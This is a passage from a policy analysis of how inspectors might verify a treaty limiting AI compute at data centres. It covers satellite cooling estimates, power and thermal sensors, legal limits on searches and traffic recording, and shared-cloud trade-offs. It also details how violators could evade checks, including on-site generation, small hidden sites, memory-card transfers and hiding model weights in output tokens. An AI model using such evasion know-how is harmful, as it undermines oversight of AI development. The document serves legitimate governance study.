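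1. Identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and measure their fans.
2. Estimate how much heat they can remove, using the specifications of hundreds of similar products.
3. Allow for heat from other equipment to get the power available to the computers, which Epoch calls IT power.
4. Divide by the power that each accelerator and its share of the server need, using other evidence about which chips the owner has.

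For example, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. That estimate also uses company disclosures.

Product specifications suggest that the cooling estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. In practice, Epoch's results have fallen between 77% and 118% of the reference values it could find, and it expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For Horinger, that means a range of about 120 to 240 megawatts. The error may be larger at unfamiliar sites, because Epoch adjusted its model using some of the same reference values. The estimate also depends on identifying the equipment correctly. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic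 for a building of that size.

Secret sites are harder to find. Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. It finds sites largely through announcements, news reports and existing databases, and a violator would not willingly supply information to any of them. It may miss many data centres below 100 megawatts, and standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside. Satellites are unlikely to detect a site at the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, which would need only about 12 kilowatts with GB300 accelerators, little more than a home charger for an electric car.

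This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Another is that developers may increasingly be able to spread a training run over many smaller sites. Baker and colleagues also treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to their main methods. The Federation is more optimistic, but mainly about checking construction and visible equipment at large sites whose location is known.

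For a challenge inspection, the more serious limitation is that cooling equipment shows what a site could run, not what it is running. If a lorry removed every rack, the chillers would still be on the roof and the estimate would not change. An optical image can show the fans but not how fast they are turning.

### Measuring power and heat from the band

Sensors in the 50-metre band could help with this. At a chemical plant, inspectors take samples there in case traces of an agent have escaped. A data centre instead gives off heat, and its power lines produce a magnetic field. No treaty specifies instruments for measuring these at AI sites, so the following is an engineering estimate.

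A sensor on the ground can measure the magnetic field of an overhead power line without touching the line. The 1,389 racks in the earlier example draw 188 megawatts, which on a 230-kilovolt line is a current of about 470 amps. Removing 240 racks would reduce the current to about 390 amps, and a sensor close to the line should detect the change. Underground cables are harder to measure because their fields largely cancel out. The method also misses electricity generated inside the fence, so a site with its own gas turbines could be using a lot of power while drawing little from the grid.

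A thermal camera could show which cooling units are warm, and it would comply with the rule that directional instruments must point inward. Epoch sometimes uses thermal images from drones to find out when a data centre has started operating. From the ground, however, a wall or the edge of the roof may hide the units. Warm weather and changes in workload would also make small temperature differences hard to interpret.

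Automatic vehicle counters would be simpler. They could count traffic all night, and inspectors could compare the counts with earlier satellite images or the site's own records. Part X requires consent for extra exit-monitoring sensors, but an AI agreement could put counters on its list of approved instruments.

All this equipment would normally arrive with the inspectors, perhaps 48 hours after the notice. If the racks had already gone, the sensors would record only the lower load, but comparing it with a satellite estimate could still be informative. If a site has enough cooling for 170 megawatts of computers but draws 10, the difference is too large to be explained by the usual error in Epoch's estimates. The owner might have an innocent explanation, such as a new building that was still half empty, so the reading would justify questions without proving a breach. Permanent sensors at declared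 sites would be more useful, because they would record the drop in load as it happened.

Sensors could also detect some activity during the wait. A forbidden training run on 10,000 H100s would use roughly 14 megawatts for 28 hours, so it would be hard for an operator to claim credibly that the site was idle. If the operator said it was serving customers, the power reading would not show whether that was true. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to identify a workload from its power use when a government is trying to disguise it. Baker and colleagues want power meters inside data centres, but they list as an unsolved problem how to predict the power a declared workload should use.

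| Method | 1,389 racks leave by lorry | Six servers leave in a van | Weights leave on a memory card or by cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Extra lorries, if the view is clear | At best, an ordinary-looking van | Nothing |
| Power-line sensor | A fall of up to 188 megawatts | A fall too small to notice | Nothing useful |
| Thermal camera | Cooling units going cold | No recognisable change | Nothing useful |
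| Vehicle counter | 82 lorries | One van | At most, an employee's car |

Copying a terabyte of data, sending it abroad or erasing it would take too little extra power to stand out at a large site, so a sensor outside the fence would show no change.

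## What limits do law, secrecy and normal operation set?

Several exit controls that might work at an AI facility would be illegal today in the United States or Britain unless a court or a minister authorised them first. Governments can change their laws, but they would still have to protect secrets unrelated to the suspected violation and keep the site's services running for its customers.

### The Convention's limits at a data centre

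The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on unreasonably delaying normal operation mainly protects a factory's deliveries. At a data centre, an hour's disconnection might stop the whole business. If an AI treaty copied the word "unreasonably", the two sides would have to argue about whether the disconnection was reasonable while customers were offline. Negotiators could avoid this by agreeing on numerical limits in advance, such as the longest permitted interruption to each fibre.

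The Convention also lets the inspected state take account of its constitutional rules on property and searches. An AI company could argue that its model weights are its most valuable property, and that inspectors would put the weights at risk by taking a copy for testing, even though the original stayed in place.

The right to protect national security would be harder to apply. If a defence ministry rented accelerators in the building under suspicion, its traffic could share a network cable with other customers' traffic, and officials could not shroud the ministry's share as they can shroud a machine. A dishonest government could also put a small military workload in every site it wanted to shield from inspection. The Convention forbids using these exceptions to conceal a violation, but inspectors would still need a way to tell the ministry's traffic from everyone else's.

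The UK Ministry of Defence warns its suppliers that some inspectors and observers may use a chemical weapons inspection to collect intelligence. For inspections under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, it tells suppliers to assume that every team includes an intelligence officer. That treaty makes secrets easier to protect, because inspectors have no right to enter a room whose entrance is less than 2 metres wide unless the room contains equipment that the treaty limits. An AI treaty could not borrow this rule, because server trays, unlike tanks, fit through narrow doors.

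### Warrants and powers of entry

Under the American procedure in govinfo's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the government first asks for the owner's consent, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government must persuade a judge to issue a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause. Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* leaves the decision to a minister.

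| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who can override a refusal | A judge | The Secretary of State |
| What the document must specify | The areas, items, data and computers to inspect, the samples, the dates and the inspectors | The area, the type of inspection, the inspectors and any observer |
| Owner's chance to object in court first | Normally none, because the judge hears only the government | None until the inspection ends |
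| Changing the area during the inspection | Probably needs another warrant | The minister can amend the authorisation |
| Obstructing the inspection | Unlawful | An offence punishable by a fine |

The American system gives owners more protection, but it could leave the government unable to provide the access it had promised. The judge must see appropriate evidence or reasons from the requesting state, which may not want to reveal its intelligence to a foreign court. A criminal warrant also requires evidence of a crime, so Congress would first have to make it a crime to breach the AI treaty. The 108 hours allowed under the chemical rules leave time to get a warrant, but the 24 hours in the MIRI draft would be tight, especially at a site with several owners. According to Tucker, the government needs a separate warrant for each owner who refuses, so a site with a landlord, a cloud company and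 a developer with its own servers could require three.

The British system is faster, and the minister can redraw the area if the perimeter changes. But a company could lose its secrets to a mistaken or abusive inspection before any court looked at the case.

Copying either law would not be enough. American law bars inspections from covering research, personnel or pricing data unless the Convention requires it. Training logs and code could well count as research data. An AI treaty would have to explicitly name logs and code, or the law implementing it might exclude the best evidence of a forbidden training run.

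### Searching people and recording traffic

Neither American nor British chemical weapons law would let inspectors search employees for memory cards. The American law exempts people leaving the site from searches unless the Convention requires otherwise. The British authorisation gives inspectors only their rights under the Convention, which also exempts people leaving. To allow these searches, both countries would need a treaty with a right to search people, and probably legislation specifying who could conduct the search and what searchers could do with a personal phone.

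It would be easier for the operator's own guards to search staff as a condition of working there, while inspectors watch. American companies that hold classified material already inspect people at random. But the guards would work for the party under suspicion, and an employee who refused a search might lose their job without inspectors gaining any right to open their bag.

American law restricts recording even the addresses on network traffic. *Pen Registers and Trap and Trace Devices* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2018) contains the rules on pen registers, which record where communications are going but not their contents. Using one normally requires a court order, and a person who knowingly breaks this rule can go to prison for up to a year. The order is fairly easy to get, because a government lawyer only has to certify that the information is likely to be relevant to a criminal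 investigation. Recording contents falls under stricter wiretap law.

In an emergency, which can include an immediate threat to national security, senior officials may authorise a pen register first and get court approval within 48 hours. An order normally forbids the telecom company to tell its customer. A cooperative government could therefore already be recording a data centre's traffic from outside when the managers hear about the inspection, which is when a transfer of weights is most likely.

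The same rules are poorly suited to permanent monitoring. Each order lasts at most 60 days and must relate to an ongoing criminal investigation, which would not exist at a site that nobody suspected. The law allows recording with the user's consent, so an operator could write consent into its contracts, but Congress would do better to authorise the meters directly. Congress should also specify whether officials may give the results to foreign inspectors, which the present rules do not cover.

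Under Britain's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, intercepting a communication means making its content available to somebody other than the sender or intended recipient. Doing this without lawful authority can lead to two years in prison. A meter that recorded only volume would not intercept communications, though a separate offence limits how public officials obtain records of who contacted whom.

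On a private network, the operator's consent removes the criminal offence, but senders and recipients can still sue the operator if it lets inspectors read their messages without lawful authority. An operator trying to prove its innocence could therefore have to pay damages to its own customers. A cloud service open to the public might not count as a private network, in which case the operator's consent would not protect the inspectors from prosecution.

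### A cloud site with 200 other customers

Suppose the developer under suspicion rents one hall in a building with 200 other customers. The whole site sends out an average of 20 gigabits a second, including 370 megabits from the developer's chatbot. The inspectors want to stop a terabyte of weights from leaving during a 24-hour wait, which requires a cap of 93 megabits a second.

| Control | Effect on the developer | Effect on the other customers |
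|---|---|---|
| Hold departing lorries for a week | Broken parts go back late | A company moving out may pay rent on two sites |
| Cap the whole site | Most of its users get no answers | A hospital cannot send scans, and overnight backups fail |
| Disconnect the whole site | All online service stops | Shops cannot take orders, and staff cannot reach their files |
| Cap only the developer's hall | It loses three-quarters of its traffic | Little, unless they rely on the chatbot |

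Capping the whole site would remove 99.5% of its traffic to control a customer that accounts for less than 2% of it. Disconnection would be worse, because a commitment to 99.99% availability allows only about 53 minutes of downtime a year. Staying offline for the full eight and a half days of the chemical timetable would equal more than two centuries of permitted downtime. Cloud contracts usually credit customers' bills, which would not cover a shop's lost sales.

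Large customers could switch to copies of their systems at other sites. Smaller ones might ask to move their data out before the disconnection, and a model could leave the site among those transfers.

A cap on the developer's hall is the fairest choice, but it works only if the hall has its own network connections and nobody can move the weights to a server next door. A treaty could require this separation for large clusters before any dispute arose. Operators would lose some flexibility, since they could no longer assign idle accelerators in one hall to whichever customer wanted them.

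### What traffic records reveal

Even without reading customers' data, inspectors could use records of traffic addresses, times and volumes to learn which companies use the site and roughly how many users each has in each country. Heavy traffic between two rivals and a law firm might reveal a planned merger, and a sharp rise in a ministry's traffic might reveal a coming military operation.

Monitoring would expose individuals too. A record that a home connection contacted a mental health service every night at 2:00 is sensitive even if the messages are encrypted. Many chat services send each token separately, so detailed records of message sizes could sometimes let an analyst infer a conversation's topic.

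The Convention prohibits inspectors from keeping material that turns out to be irrelevant, which at a shared cloud facility would be nearly everything they recorded.

### Possible accommodations

The least intrusive option is to measure only the total volume of traffic, not addresses. The totals would reveal little about any one customer, and in the United States such a meter might fall outside the pen register rules. But the site in the example sends a terabyte every seven minutes, so a model sent out could easily go unnoticed in the building's total. A separate meter for each hall would be more useful, though it would reveal more about any customer that had a hall to itself.

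Building the meter jointly might reassure both sides, but each would worry that the other had hidden something in the chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite research finding that no single technique can adequately verify a chip against a highly capable adversary. Their own hashing scheme does not rely on a chip that both sides must trust. It also delays traffic briefly so that nobody can hide a message in its timing. A 10-millisecond delay would not bother a chatbot's users, but a share-trading firm in the same building might object.

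The design protects customers from the inspectors better than it protects them from the operator, which must keep the traffic itself for as long as the agreement requires. That could create a huge archive of private conversations, which hackers and police forces would both want. European data protection law lets people ask companies to erase their personal data, so governments would have to legally require operators to keep it. The scheme is also less suited to a shared cloud than to a site that serves a language model, because cloud customers may hold their own encryption keys and run programs unrelated to AI. There may also be a dispute about where to check the records, since American law forbids sending chemical samples from inspections to laboratories abroad, and Congress might well want the same rule for AI data.

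Another possibility is to seal the traffic records and open them only for specified hours and on a stated suspicion. The inspectors and the inspected state could each hold part of the key. They would have time to argue about opening the records, because the records would still be there afterwards, unlike a lorry that has left the site. They would also have to agree on who judges the suspicion. If the inspected state can refuse, it can hide a violation, but if the inspectors decide alone, the seal does not protect the state. Both might accept a panel of judges from other countries. Sealing would not solve the legal problem, because American law restricts the act of recording, and the British definition of interception includes recording content so that somebody can read it later.

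Inspectors and hosts could choose which lorries to search by adapting the method that Cankaya and colleagues use to produce random numbers. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, both reveal their numbers, and the combination determines which lorry is searched. Two sealed envelopes at the gate would be enough. Inspectors could not then use searches to study one supplier's deliveries, and the host could not steer them away from a particular lorry. But random choice also prevents inspectors from acting on a tip, so they should keep a few searches for lorries they choose themselves.

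Compensation would make false alarms easier to accept. Under American law (govinfo), owners can sue the government if chemical inspectors take their property, including trade secrets, but they must give a year's notice. Once an owner has made a basic case, the government has to disprove it. Under British law, the minister may reimburse expenses but does not have to. Neither law clearly covers sales a cloud customer loses while the site is offline.

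The sums could be large. The $8.5 million that a disconnected chatbot service would lose in the earlier example is roughly a tenth of the OPCW's annual budget. Making the requesting state pay whenever inspectors found nothing would discourage frivolous requests, but it would also discourage honest ones and reward a violator that had cleared the site in time.

### Too intrusive to accept, or too weak to work?

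The American debate over the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that governments would resist strong controls. The Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* argued that the treaty undermined protection against unreasonable searches, even after the Clinton administration had agreed to require warrants. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than needed, and attached 28 conditions (Clinton, 1997, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*).

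Those conditions, as listed on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, required a warrant for a challenge inspection in the United States if the owner did not consent. They also required the President to seek an urgent challenge inspection abroad if he found persuasive evidence of a violation that threatened American security. Other governments would probably also like AI inspections to be strict abroad and gentle at home, but they cannot all have both.

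Governments sometimes accept fast inspections when the inspectors' rights are narrow. British defence suppliers can expect only five to eight hours' notice of an inspection under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which covers large objects such as tanks and aircraft. Governments might accept equally short notice under an AI treaty if inspectors were allowed only to count racks and record lorries.

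Critics could fairly reply that such a treaty would miss the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that physical inspections are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Even the much more intrusive design by Cankaya and colleagues has a serious gap. They estimate that an operator could hide about a tenth of a bit in each token of a model's ordinary output. In the worst case, a site with 200,000 accelerators could send out 40 megabits a second this way, or a terabyte in under three days. They describe ways to narrow the gap, but these depend on reproducing the model's output exactly or adding noise to it.

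Getting consent in advance could make stronger controls acceptable. A government could license large clusters only if the operator agreed to meters, searches and entry, and the operator could put matching terms in its contracts with staff and customers. The government would then not need to seek a warrant at short notice when an owner refused. But the American chemical weapons law forbids the government to require people to give up constitutional rights in return for a contract or benefit. If Congress put the same clause in an AI law, companies could argue that a licence was a benefit, and the courts would have to decide whether the advance consent was valid.
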